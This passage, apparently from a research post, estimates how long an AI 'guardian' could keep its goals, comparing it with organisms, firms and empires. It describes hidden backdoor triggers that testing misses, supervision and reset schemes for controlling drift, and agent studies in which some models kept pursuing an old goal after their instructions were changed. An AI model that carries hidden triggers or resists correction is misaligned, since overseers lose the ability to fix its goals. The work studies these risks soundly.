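A guardian's parts could drift from its original goals without having any intentions. Suppose a guardian runs thousands of factories, and a faulty program in one of them orders slightly more spare parts than the factory needs. That factory breaks down less often, expands faster, and installs the same program in the new factories it equips. After enough rounds, most factories have the fault. This is close to Nelson and Masel's account of cancer, except that the factories stop supporting people, whereas cancer cells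 stop supporting the body.

Ellen's post *The convergent dynamic we missed* uses temperature as an example of the conflict between machines and life. Making chips involves melting silicon at over 1,400 °C, computers run best when very cold, and people can't live at either temperature. But people can live next to a chip factory, and a commenter replied that a guardian could put most of its industry on uninhabited planets.

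According to the post, Landry estimates that the process would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen expects it to be fast because machines could reuse existing software instead of evolving from scratch, and could make new hardware within days or months. These are reasons to think machines would change faster than animals, but they don't imply any particular number of years.

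### Is enough control possible?

Ellen and several critics agree that the argument depends mainly on the fifth step, the claim that no system could have enough control. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* supports this claim with a comparison from physics. The molecules in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny errors in a forecast of their paths grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. If the effects of a guardian's actions behave more like the three bodies, the guardian can't predict which of its parts will go wrong, but the post doesn't try to prove that the effects behave this way.

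Even an unpredictable system can be controllable, though. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. Similarly, one commenter said that people run complicated engineered systems with very low failure rates by spending extra on backups and not pushing them to their limits, so that small errors cancel out instead of growing. Another commenter answered that a Boeing jet had lost a door in flight even after two earlier crashes had led to closer checks.

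The thermostat works because temperature is easy to measure. Nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring whether a machine's goals are still right, and this is the best part of Ellen's case. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen accepts that error correction works for single bits, where it's clear what counts as an error, but argues that errors become harder to define at higher levels. For example, an attacker can plant a hidden trigger in a neural network, a program that learns from data, so that it behaves normally until it receives a particular input. Some triggers are practically impossible to find even with full access to the network, and checks for damaged bits would not detect them.

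A guardian could try to build an internal defence like the body's defence against cancer. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* leaves open whether this would work better than a human immune system. Ellen gives two reasons to expect it to fail. First, inspectors remove the faults they can see, which leaves the hidden ones to spread. Second, evolution maintains an immune system because it helps an animal survive and breed, but a defence that restrained machines for the sake of people would slow the machines' growth, so Ellen expects selection to remove it.

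The earlier example of imperfect inspection showed that hidden faults are a serious problem. But selection can weaken the defence itself only if the defence varies between parts of the guardian. A commenter on Ellen's post suggested that many copies of an AI could keep checking all of each other's software and shut down any copy that had changed. Even a single corrupted bit would then take an extremely long time to become established. This would protect the guardian's fixed parts well, but not the parts that learn.

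Selection also doesn't have to be blind. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition between AI systems will make them selfish. Hendrycks's case rests on three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit the differences. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet these conditions, but point out that domesticated animals meet them too, and breeders can select for docility by choosing which animals to keep. An AI that improved itself could similarly choose which of its new features to keep.

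A guardian could therefore act as the breeder of its own parts. But breeders can select only for traits they notice. Boudry and Friederich mention that some new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous because a dormant gene became active. They also agree that AI systems could be a grave danger if they had "gone feral" and were reproducing and competing without supervision.

Several critics think a guardian with the right goals would foresee the problem and redesign itself or shut down. Shutting down might not work if its parts had already spread around the world, because the parts hardest to switch off would be left running.

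The theory's timescale matters at least as much as whether it is true. If Landry's 500 years were about right, Goertzel's 200-year nanny might finish its job in time, but a million-year guardian would have almost no chance. If the process took a billion years, it would pose little threat to either. Substrate-needs convergence is a plausible hazard, but these posts don't show that it is unstoppable or how quickly it would act.

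### Storing a goal exactly

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the optimistic case. It starts with keeping a stored goal intact, which computers already do well.

The simplest method is to keep several copies and regularly reset each bit to the value found in most of them. Suppose a guardian's storage is so poor that each bit has a 1% chance of flipping each year, and a computer corrects the copies at the end of the year. The table shows how quickly the error rate falls as copies are added, assuming that they fail independently.

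| Copies | Chance that the majority gets a bit wrong in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million |
| 25 | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹ |

With 25 copies, a file of a trillion bits would have a 95% chance of lasting a million years without a wrong bit. An unprotected stretch of human DNA only 1,000 letters long has a 65% chance of lasting that long unchanged. Modern error-correcting codes can achieve the same reliability as the 25 copies with much less storage.

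Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by performing each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The number of machines needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a billion billion steps needs about twice as many machines as one with a billion.

All of this assumes errors are independent. If a meteor hits a computer, no code stored inside it can help, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose spreading copies across the Earth and eventually through space. Spreading them out wouldn't protect against a flaw that every copy shares.

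A computer, unlike the germline, can check a file against a stored reference. It often does this with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file that will almost certainly differ if the file has changed. The computer can then repair the file before the error does any harm, without anything having to die. This form of selection would still work in a guardian so reliable that its versions almost never failed.

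A fixed reference also stops small changes from adding up. Suppose each new version of a guardian agrees with the previous one on 99% of test cases, and the differences never cancel out. After 100 upgrades, the latest version would agree with the first on only 37% of the cases, even though each upgrade had looked harmless. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the trend early.

A written goal can be ambiguous even if its wording is perfectly preserved. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests storing goals as entire minds, either AI systems or digital copies of human brains. Before storage, an AI could spend a long time discussing difficult cases with the people whose goals it was meant to preserve. Later generations could start up the stored AI and ask what it thought of a new situation.

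### Why exact storage is not enough

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that error correction "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". A guardian has to learn about new threats, and what it learns could change what it values. Engineers might be able to keep its goals in a separate file that learning doesn't change. But human values seem to be mixed in with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if a guardian's mind worked the same way, any lesson might shift its goals slightly.

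Their main solution is to limit the power of any system that has been learning for a long time. AI systems doing routine work would often return to an earlier state that had passed thorough tests. Systems that needed a long memory would work under supervisors that had learned less and so had fewer chances to drift. For a major decision, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original AI, tell them only what they needed to know, and present the evidence to each in a different order. The copies would then compare their conclusions.

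Majority votes would help with random drift, but they would amplify errors that the copies share. Suppose 101 copies judge a question, and each has an independent 40% chance of being wrong. The majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time. But if something about the question misleads all the copies, so that each has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

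Tests can also miss a system that behaves badly only when it receives an input the testers can't produce. For example, the trigger might be the two prime factors of a particular huge number. The system could check them instantly by multiplying them together, but the testers might need longer than the age of the universe to find them. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests closely supervising any system that receives such an unusual input and examining its internal computations for signs of bad intentions. Nobody knows whether advanced AI systems will be understandable enough for such an examination.

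The proposals also mostly concern AI of roughly human ability, tested by systems that are at least as capable, whereas a guardian is superintelligent by definition. The paper's proposal for testing a stronger AI is to make each new version only slightly more capable and have many copies of the old version check it. That seems sensible, but reaching superintelligence this way could take many upgrades, and the goals could shift during each one.

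As a last resort, an institution could stop learning. It could avoid any idea that seemed to disturb its values, halt progress in philosophy or even freeze technology everywhere. This would remove most causes of drift, but it could also leave the institution trapped on Earth when the planet became uninhabitable. This approach suits a guardian especially badly, because new threats would keep appearing. A guardian that froze human thought to protect its own values might also create the kind of inescapable dystopia that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

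Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call their arguments about storing information and preventing outside disruption "solid", but are less certain that AI systems can have the intended goals and keep them. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability on Earth for millions of years, since even a completely stagnant civilisation could achieve that. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and suggest at least a 20% probability that this is feasible.

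These estimates are about what a determined, well-resourced institution could achieve, so they don't give the odds that a guardian built in a hurry would keep its goals.

### When the world no longer fits the goal

A perfectly preserved goal can become hard to apply. Suppose a guardian's instructions are to protect humans. After 200,000 years, some people's descendants might have changed their genes so much that they could no longer have children with anyone else, and others might live as software. A checksum could confirm that the stored instructions hadn't changed, but not whether these descendants count as human. AI researchers call a related problem an ontological crisis, in which the concepts used to define a goal no longer match the system's understanding of the world.

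A fresh copy of the original guardian could give an opinion, but it would know nothing about the past 200,000 years. It would have to learn a great deal before it could judge, and resets are supposed to limit learning. Formation Research, which studies how societies could become locked into one state, notes that restarting an AI would return it to goals that no longer fit the world.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests three signs that a guardian's values have drifted, as opposed to responding properly to new facts:

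- Its wishes plainly contradict a clearly stated original value.
- An earlier version, given a fair summary of the later version's reasoning, is confident that it has broken a rule that was never meant to be broken.
- Its conclusions depend on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

These tests would probably catch many cases of drift, but they would also flag some improvements as drift. If slave owners had built a guardian in 1700 to preserve their idea of a good society, its original version would have treated the abolition of slavery as a serious error. Formation Research accepts that digital error correction could preserve values almost perfectly, and worries that those values could be bad. It proposes remedies that include adding errors on purpose and designing AI systems to stop working after a set time.

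Keeping the original goals is desirable only if they were good or included a safe way to revise them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be best to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But an attacker could try to exploit any approved way of changing a guardian's goals.

### Do today's AI agents keep their goals?

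Researchers have started to measure goal drift in AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks over many steps. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, asked four models to manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent's goal was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails from staff and investors pushed it towards the other goal without directly telling it to switch.

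The researchers scored each agent's drift from 0 to 1, based on how much less of its budget went to suitable shares than in a run without pressure. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Instructions that called it the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest test, but every model drifted to some extent.

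Newer models do much better in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. But many newer models drifted too when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. In one version of the test, most of them put new money into the right shares but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drifting across the tests.

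Resetting a guardian to a fresh copy might not remove its drift, because the copy would have to read some record of what its predecessor had been doing. It could pick up the drift from that record even if its own software were perfect.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether the models would accept a deliberate change of goal by rewriting an agent's instructions partway through. Two of the models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A guardian that did the same would resist pressure to abandon good goals, but it would also resist correction if its goals were bad.

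Other studies suggest several ways drift can begin. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) identifies three likely factors in the drift of agents that write software: how well the instructions fit the model's own values, outside pressure, and the material that builds up as the agent works. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that repeatedly summarises its notes can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one. The paper proposes measuring such changes against a reference record. A guardian could similarly check its goals against a stored original.

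An agent can also lose sight of its main goal while doing a smaller job. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks answers and rejects ones that are already good enough. A guardian's threat detector could fail the same way by treating more and more harmless activity as dangerous.

These experiments provide very little evidence about drift over a million years. Menon and colleagues ran each version of the investment test ten times, and each run covered 30 simulated quarters, so each model managed a fund for 75 simulated years in total. Even if a model never drifted in that time, we could conclude only that its annual chance of drifting was probably below 1 in 33, using the method that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to human extinction. The million-year target is an annual chance of 1 in 9.5 million. The models also stayed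 fixed during the tests while their input text changed, whereas a guardian would have to keep learning and replacing parts of itself.

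## Are living systems a better model than institutions?

Human institutions are the obvious alternative to hydra, trees and species as a reference class, because people would assign a guardian its job, as they do with a government agency. Researchers have also estimated death rates for firms, empires and premodern states, using the same survival statistics that biologists use for animals.

### How long do firms last?

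In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database, and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

A listed company's risk of disappearing stayed roughly constant as it aged, so one that had been listed for 30 years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for ten. The estimated risk depends on how researchers treat companies that were still listed in 2009. Leaving them out gives 9.9% a year, which is too high because it omits many of the longest-lived companies. Including them gives 5.8%, which means half of all companies disappear within about 12 years.

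British data fit an annual hazard of 5.8% better than one of 9.9%. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that 19 of 1,513 UK companies survived the 70 years from 1948. The lower rate would leave about 26 survivors, and the higher rate would leave one or two.

Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of these deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for only 8%. If only bankruptcy and liquidation counted as deaths, the hazard would be about 0.46% a year and the mean life about 215 years, instead of 17. That estimate is too high, because buyers often take over firms that are already failing, and the database lists the cause of another 28% of deaths only as "other". Still, the definition of death can change a firm's expected lifespan more than tenfold.

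Earlier researchers had suggested several reasons why a firm's hazard might change with age. New firms may be fragile because they lack experience, or safe until their starting capital runs out. Old firms may build up rules that make them slow to adapt, or become so specialised that a change in the market ruins them. Daepp and colleagues found slightly fewer deaths than expected in the first few years after listing, which fits the starting-capital explanation. But a company has usually survived its riskiest years before it lists, so the study is weak evidence about the dangers of being new. Those dangers could be severe for a guardian, which would be the first of its kind.

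### Do empires and states age?

In 2011, Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600. They lasted about 220 years on average, and their lifespans fitted a constant hazard. Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025) repeated the test with 168 empires from the past five thousand years and found the same pattern, with a mean of 298 years. At least five of the 168 lasted more than a thousand years, and a constant hazard predicts about six.

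Marten Scheffer and colleagues got a different result in 2023 when they analysed 324 premodern states, as described in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The risk that a state would end rose over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes their conclusion that new states have "some benefit of youth", which fades.

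Ageing of this kind makes very long lives much rarer, even if the average stays the same. Suppose states last 200 years on average. With a constant hazard, about 1 in 150 would reach a thousand years. If the hazard instead rose steadily from zero for 200 years and then stayed at about 0.89% a year, the average would be the same, but only about 1 in 3,000 states would reach a thousand.

The two studies may disagree partly because they count different things. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the dataset that Scheffer's team used. Kemp left out states whose status or dates were too uncertain, including Elam and the Venetian Empire, two of the five longest-lasting entries on Ciliberti's list. Scheffer's team also left out everything after 1800, which removes three of the four shortest-lived empires that Ciliberti names, including the Third Reich. Kemp's definition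 also required institutions that could work without a charismatic ruler, which would exclude conquests that fall apart when the conqueror dies. Having fewer very short and very long lives in a sample makes its hazard seem to rise with age.

This can't be the full explanation, because the same rise appeared in Seshat, a historical database with 291 entries. But Kemp used Seshat as a source, so the two datasets overlap. Kemp's article *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (Bangladesh Post, 2025) adds that the rise remained when the team excluded dynasties, which often end in quarrels over succession.

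Other evidence for ageing is suggestive. The same article reports that the populations of early farmers in Europe and Pueblo societies in the American Southwest recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before they collapsed. Scheffer says in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that most premodern states left no data of this kind. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits the growth and decline of empires' territory with a type of curve that also describes biological growth. But an empire's size is a poor guide to its risk of ending. Ciliberti found that empires lasting less than three centuries typically stayed near their maximum size until they collapsed.

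In Kemp's dataset, "ended" also covers very different events. It can mean the collapse of a whole society, or something closer to a change of government than to a death, such as a coup that replaced one dynasty with another or Rome's change from a republic to an empire.

### The hazard table

The table compares institutions with the living things described earlier. Nobody has published a death rate for bristlecone pines, so their row uses the rate for other conifers in old, dry forests in the American Southwest, which *Tree mortality* puts at 0.2% to 0.3% a year. The row for states uses the hypothetical rising hazard above. An asterisk marks a figure that is extrapolated beyond observations or taken from another case.

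| System | Hazard per year | Mean life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed firms | 5.8% | 17 years | 1 in 10²⁵* | Practically zero* |
| Premodern states | Rises to 0.89%* | 200 years | 1 in 3,000* | Practically zero* |
| Empires | 0.34% to 0.45% | 220 to 298 years | 1% to 3.5% | Practically zero* |
| Hydra, ten laboratory cohorts | 0.6% | 167 years* | 0.25%* | Practically zero* |
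| Hydra, two best cohorts | 0.1% | 1,000 years* | 37%* | Practically zero* |
| Bristlecone pines | 0.2% to 0.3%* | 330 to 500 years* | 5% to 14%* | Practically zero* |
| Mammal species, from fossils | 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 560,000 | 560,000 to 2.5 million years | Over 99.8% | 17% to 67% |
| Marine invertebrate species | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 5 million | 5 to 10 million years | Over 99.9% | 82% to 90% |

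"Practically zero" here means less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰. The exact numbers have no practical meaning, since nobody knows whether the hazards would stay the same for anywhere near that long. Even for bristlecones, a single rate is a simplification. *Seven millennia of population dynamics in a high-altitude population of bristlecone pine* reconstructed one population's history from living trees and ancient dead wood and found that its demographic rates had varied substantially.

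Hydra, bristlecones and empires look similar in the table. An empire has a 40% to 51% chance of lasting the 200 years that Goertzel's nanny AI would need, compared with 30% for a hydra in the ten ordinary cohorts. The big gap is between species and individual things, whether living or not.

Comparing an empire with a species is therefore unfair to institutions. An empire is more like one organism, and the institutional counterpart of a species would be something like statehood in general, which continues as long as any state exists. Kemp's earliest states date from about 3100 BC. By the method Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for humanity, five thousand unbroken years of states imply that the annual chance of statehood ending is probably below 1 in 2,200. The true figure could be far lower, but the record is too short to show it, so biology's advantage here comes partly from having been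 around longer.

The shape of the survival curve doesn't help us choose between the two classes either. *Models of Extinction* shows an exponential curve for one of Van Valen's fossil groups, with a time constant of 4.41 million years, which is the mean life if the hazard is constant. Firms and empires follow the same kind of curve over decades and centuries, and Žliobaitė points out that the lengths of phone calls do too. A constant hazard appears wherever many independent events could each end something, whatever it is made of.

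Astronomers face a similar choice when they estimate how long alien civilisations last. *Contact Inequality* (2020) assumes a constant hazard, partly because an exponential curve fits the lifespans of Earth's living things well. It acknowledges the objection that anything old has presumably developed traits that help it survive. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) lets the hazard change over time. In one of its scenarios, the hazard rises for a civilisation's first thousand years, stays constant until about year ten thousand, and then falls.

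A risk of failure that falls with age would help a guardian less than one might hope. Suppose that 37% of guardians survive their first thousand years. A guardian that takes that long to become safe will probably fail first. If the risk per year stayed constant, about 1 in 22,000 guardians would survive for ten thousand years. If it fell in inverse proportion to the square root of age, about 4% would survive that long, but only about 1 in 54 trillion would last a million years.

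### Why the germline isn't in the table

Researchers can calculate a hazard rate for firms because they can count how many were at risk of ending and how many did. They have neither count for the germline, because lines of cells that died out in LUCA's time left no descendants and almost no fossils.

It is also unclear which unit to count. In the earlier model of dividing cells, each cell has a 50% chance of dying before it divides, but the whole population might last for billions of years. The germline's hazard could therefore be almost anything, depending on whether the unit is a cell, a branch or all of life.

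The germline shows that very long survival is possible, but we can't use it to estimate how likely such survival is. If we treat all of life as a single case that has survived for 4.2 billion years, the method used above for statehood would put the annual hazard below about 1 in 1.8 billion. But that method works only if observers could have appeared early in the record, and life on Earth took about four billion years to produce scientists.

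### Which features does a guardian share?

A reference class is useful if its members fail for the same reasons as the new case. The table compares an AI guardian with living systems and institutions on eight features that affect survival.

| Feature | Living systems | Institutions | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | Automatic and refined by selection | Depends on people noticing problems | Could be automatic, but would be new |
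| Replaceable parts | Cells, but rarely whole organs | Staff, buildings and rules | Almost everything |
| Assigned goals | None | Charters, laws and mandates | Protecting humanity |
| Planning | Little or none in most species | Usually years or decades ahead | Possibly centuries ahead |
| Intelligent opponents | Mainly people | Rival states, firms and rebels | People and perhaps other AIs |
| Internal politics | Competition between cells | Factions, careers and succession | Possible between its parts |
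| Number of copies | Often millions | Usually one | Chosen by its designers |
| Environmental change | Often slow, but sometimes sudden | Fast | Probably fast |

An AI guardian could maintain itself much as a living thing does, but its purpose would be more like an institution's. Counting the features it shares with each wouldn't settle which is the better model, because some features cause many more failures than others.

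Intelligent opponents matter a great deal for states. In the computer model of Old World history in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, growing neighbours annexed about 70% of states. The other 30% collapsed from within, when the elite outnumbered the positions available to them. A guardian with an empire's hazard of 0.34% a year would last about 300 years on average. If no rival could conquer it, its hazard would fall by about 70% and its mean life would rise to about 1,000 years, but the hazard would still be almost 10,000 times too high for the million-year target.

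Even that may be optimistic. In the model, the largest empires faced the fewest rivals but didn't last correspondingly longer, because they all eventually collapsed from within. The modellers built in this internal collapse, so it isn't independent evidence that dominant powers must fail. But it does show how an empire that escapes one cause of collapse can still fall to another.

A guardian could avoid some of the internal causes too. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that coups often depend on soldiers or officials changing sides, and that loyal AI systems could replace these people. AI systems also wouldn't die of old age and leave a succession crisis. This second advantage may be small, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

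Institutions are also the better model for the pace of change a guardian would face. Selection needs many generations to adapt a species, while a new technology can transform a state's situation within one lifetime. The printing press, for example, helped spread Protestantism across Europe. A guardian would exist because technology was changing quickly, so its early centuries would probably look more like political history than like a stable period in the fossil record.

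### The case for biology

Life has lasted much longer than any institution, and its repair systems have worked over a huge number of generations. Hydra also show that a complex body can maintain itself for years without measurable ageing.

Self-repair is a fairly strong argument for using living systems as the model. Institutions need people to run them, whereas cells find and fix their own damage without outside help. If a guardian's machinery had to keep working when nobody understood it well enough to intervene, an organism such as the hydra would be a closer model than a government ministry. But cells have had to deal with radiation, heat and chemical damage, and very rarely with an intelligent attacker looking for a flaw in the repair system.

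On current evidence, institutions are at least as good a demonstration as living systems that something complex can avoid ageing. Listed firms have a flat hazard over the decades for which anyone has followed them, and Ciliberti's empires have one over centuries, meaning that their risk of ending does not change with age. The hydra experiment, by comparison, ran for about eight years.

Life's long record makes living systems a better model only if a guardian could survive as a lineage does, by losing most of its members while the rest change. A guardian that had to remain a single system would be more comparable to hydra and trees, which have no clear advantage over institutions in the hazard table.

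### The case for institutions

Institutions are the only long-lasting things in these comparisons that people create for a purpose, such as the one set out in a central bank's mandate or a charity's charter. Institutions can also fail in ways that have no good equivalent in a tree. An institution's leaders, or the people it is supposed to regulate, can capture it and use it for their own ends. Neglect can leave it running but no longer doing its job properly.

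A guardian could fail in both ways. Somebody could take control of it, or it could rot unnoticed, as Hanson fears.

The institutional record includes the relevant kinds of failure, capture and neglect, but the hazard rates above don't measure them, which weakens this case. A firm that gives up its founders' purpose still counts as alive if it reports sales, and so does a state that robs its own people. Some states came close to doing so. Kemp cites a calculation that wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three quarters of the way to the theoretical maximum.

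The records are also old. Scheffer told Resource that modern technology and international trade may make today's states more stable than premodern ones, and that past results don't guarantee future ones. Few premodern rulers could learn within a day what was happening at their borders, and none could keep exact copies of themselves.

The studies of empires and states don't support the idea that institutions become safer as they age. *Theories and Models* describes Nassim Taleb's version of this idea, in which human projects and even civilisations become more robust the longer they last. But Ciliberti found that the risk of ending stays constant with age, and Scheffer's team found that it rises and then stays high. On this evidence, a guardian wouldn't become safer as it got older.

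### The case for neither

A guardian's engineers could choose its structure, test it in simulations, copy it exactly and correct the same flaw in every copy at once. No animal or empire has had all of these advantages. On this view, neither living systems nor institutions are a good basis for estimating how long a guardian could last.

This is a good reason to distrust any single number in the hazard table, but not to expect a long life. Someone who rejects every reference class has only engineering arguments left, and those are least reliable for a machine nobody has built. New designs also tend to fail early in ways their designers didn't foresee.

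An institution's design may also affect how long it lasts less than its designers hope. People have organised states in many ways, but Scheffer reports very little difference in survival between constitutional forms. A machine might follow its design more faithfully than people follow a constitution. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a better plan on paper will last much longer.

Copying is the strongest part of this case, but it helps much less if the copies share a flaw, as clonal crops do. It's easier to reject the average lifespans of living things and institutions than to ignore how they fail.

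### Is it cherry-picking to choose germlines and ancient trees?

Most organisms die young and most lineages end quickly, but someone who wants a guardian to look durable can choose bristlecones instead of mayflies, or the germline instead of a random microbe, as the model. Live Science's *Ancient trees form bloodlines that bolster forests for thousands of years* puts the death rate of mature trees in established forests at about 1.5% to 2% a year. At that rate, a mature tree lives another 50 to 67 years on average, and this excludes the many seedlings, most of the total, that never mature.

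This is a problem if the example is used to make predictions. One bristlecone is enough to show that a tree can live for 4,800 years, but it would be a mistake to use that tree to estimate how long the next seedling will live.

Extreme cases can still contain information about design, if they are too extreme to be luck. An early version of the forest model described earlier, *Old and ancient trees are life history lottery winners*, found that the oldest tree gets older as the forest gets bigger or the death rate falls. If N things share a constant hazard h, the age at which only one of them is likely to be left is

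t = ln(N) / h

The next table compares that age with the real record. The number of companies is a round figure that Daepp and colleagues used in a similar calculation, and the number of bristlecones is a guess.

| Group | Number | Hazard per year | Oldest expected from luck | Actual oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 100 million | 5.8% | 320 years | 1,428 years |
| Empires | 168 | 0.34% | 1,500 years | About 2,000 years |
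| Bristlecone pines | 1 million | 0.25% | 5,500 years | Over 4,800 years |

Given the average hazard of their group, luck could easily explain the oldest bristlecone and the oldest empires, but it can't explain the oldest company. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese builder of Buddhist temples, lasted from AD 578 until its liquidation in 2006. Its hazard must have been much lower than that of a typical listed firm for most of that time. Demand for temples probably changed much less than demand for most products, which would have helped. A guardian's job would be less stable because it would have to deal with new threats.

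The bristlecones' surroundings alone don't explain their low average hazard. *A reference genome sequence for the exceptionally long-lived Great Basin bristlecone pine* cites an argument that two other pines, which grow only slightly lower on the mountains, don't live nearly as long. If so, bristlecones must have some inherited advantage, which makes them a reasonable source of ideas for a guardian's design.

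A fair way to select cases is by a trait that a guardian would have, regardless of how long the cases lasted. For example, one could take every organism that constantly renews its cells, or every species with a worldwide range. Such widespread species do tend to last longer than average. Selecting organisms that don't age works badly, because Jones and colleagues found almost no relationship between how steeply a species ages and how long it lives. The germline can't be selected fairly at all, because nobody can include the lineages that had its traits and died out.

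### The answer depends on what has to last

Biology is the better model for how long a self-maintaining physical system could persist. Living systems are the only complex systems known to have lasted for millions of years, and the fossil record includes enough failures to estimate the rate at which they fail.

Living systems and institutions are more evenly matched as models if a guardian has to keep working as well as survive. A species has no function that it can stop performing while it survives, so its duration doesn't measure how well it works. Hydra and bristlecones are more useful than species because researchers have tested whether their tissues and fertility decline. Institutions are useful because some look healthy until they meet a serious challenge, like the empires that stayed close to their greatest size until they fell.

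If the guardian's purpose has to stay the same, biology is of very little use as a model, because nobody assigned living things a purpose. Institutions are the better model, but their usable record covers centuries at most, and nobody seems to have measured how often they abandon their founding goals.

These risks add up, so the largest one mostly determines how long the protection lasts. Suppose a guardian has an empire's hazard of 0.34% a year and a separate 1% chance each year of abandoning its purpose. It would protect people for about 75 years on average. If its hardware became as durable as the longest-lasting marine species, with a hazard of 1 in 10 million a year, the average would rise only to about 100 years. After that, the guardian would probably keep running for millions of years without doing its job.
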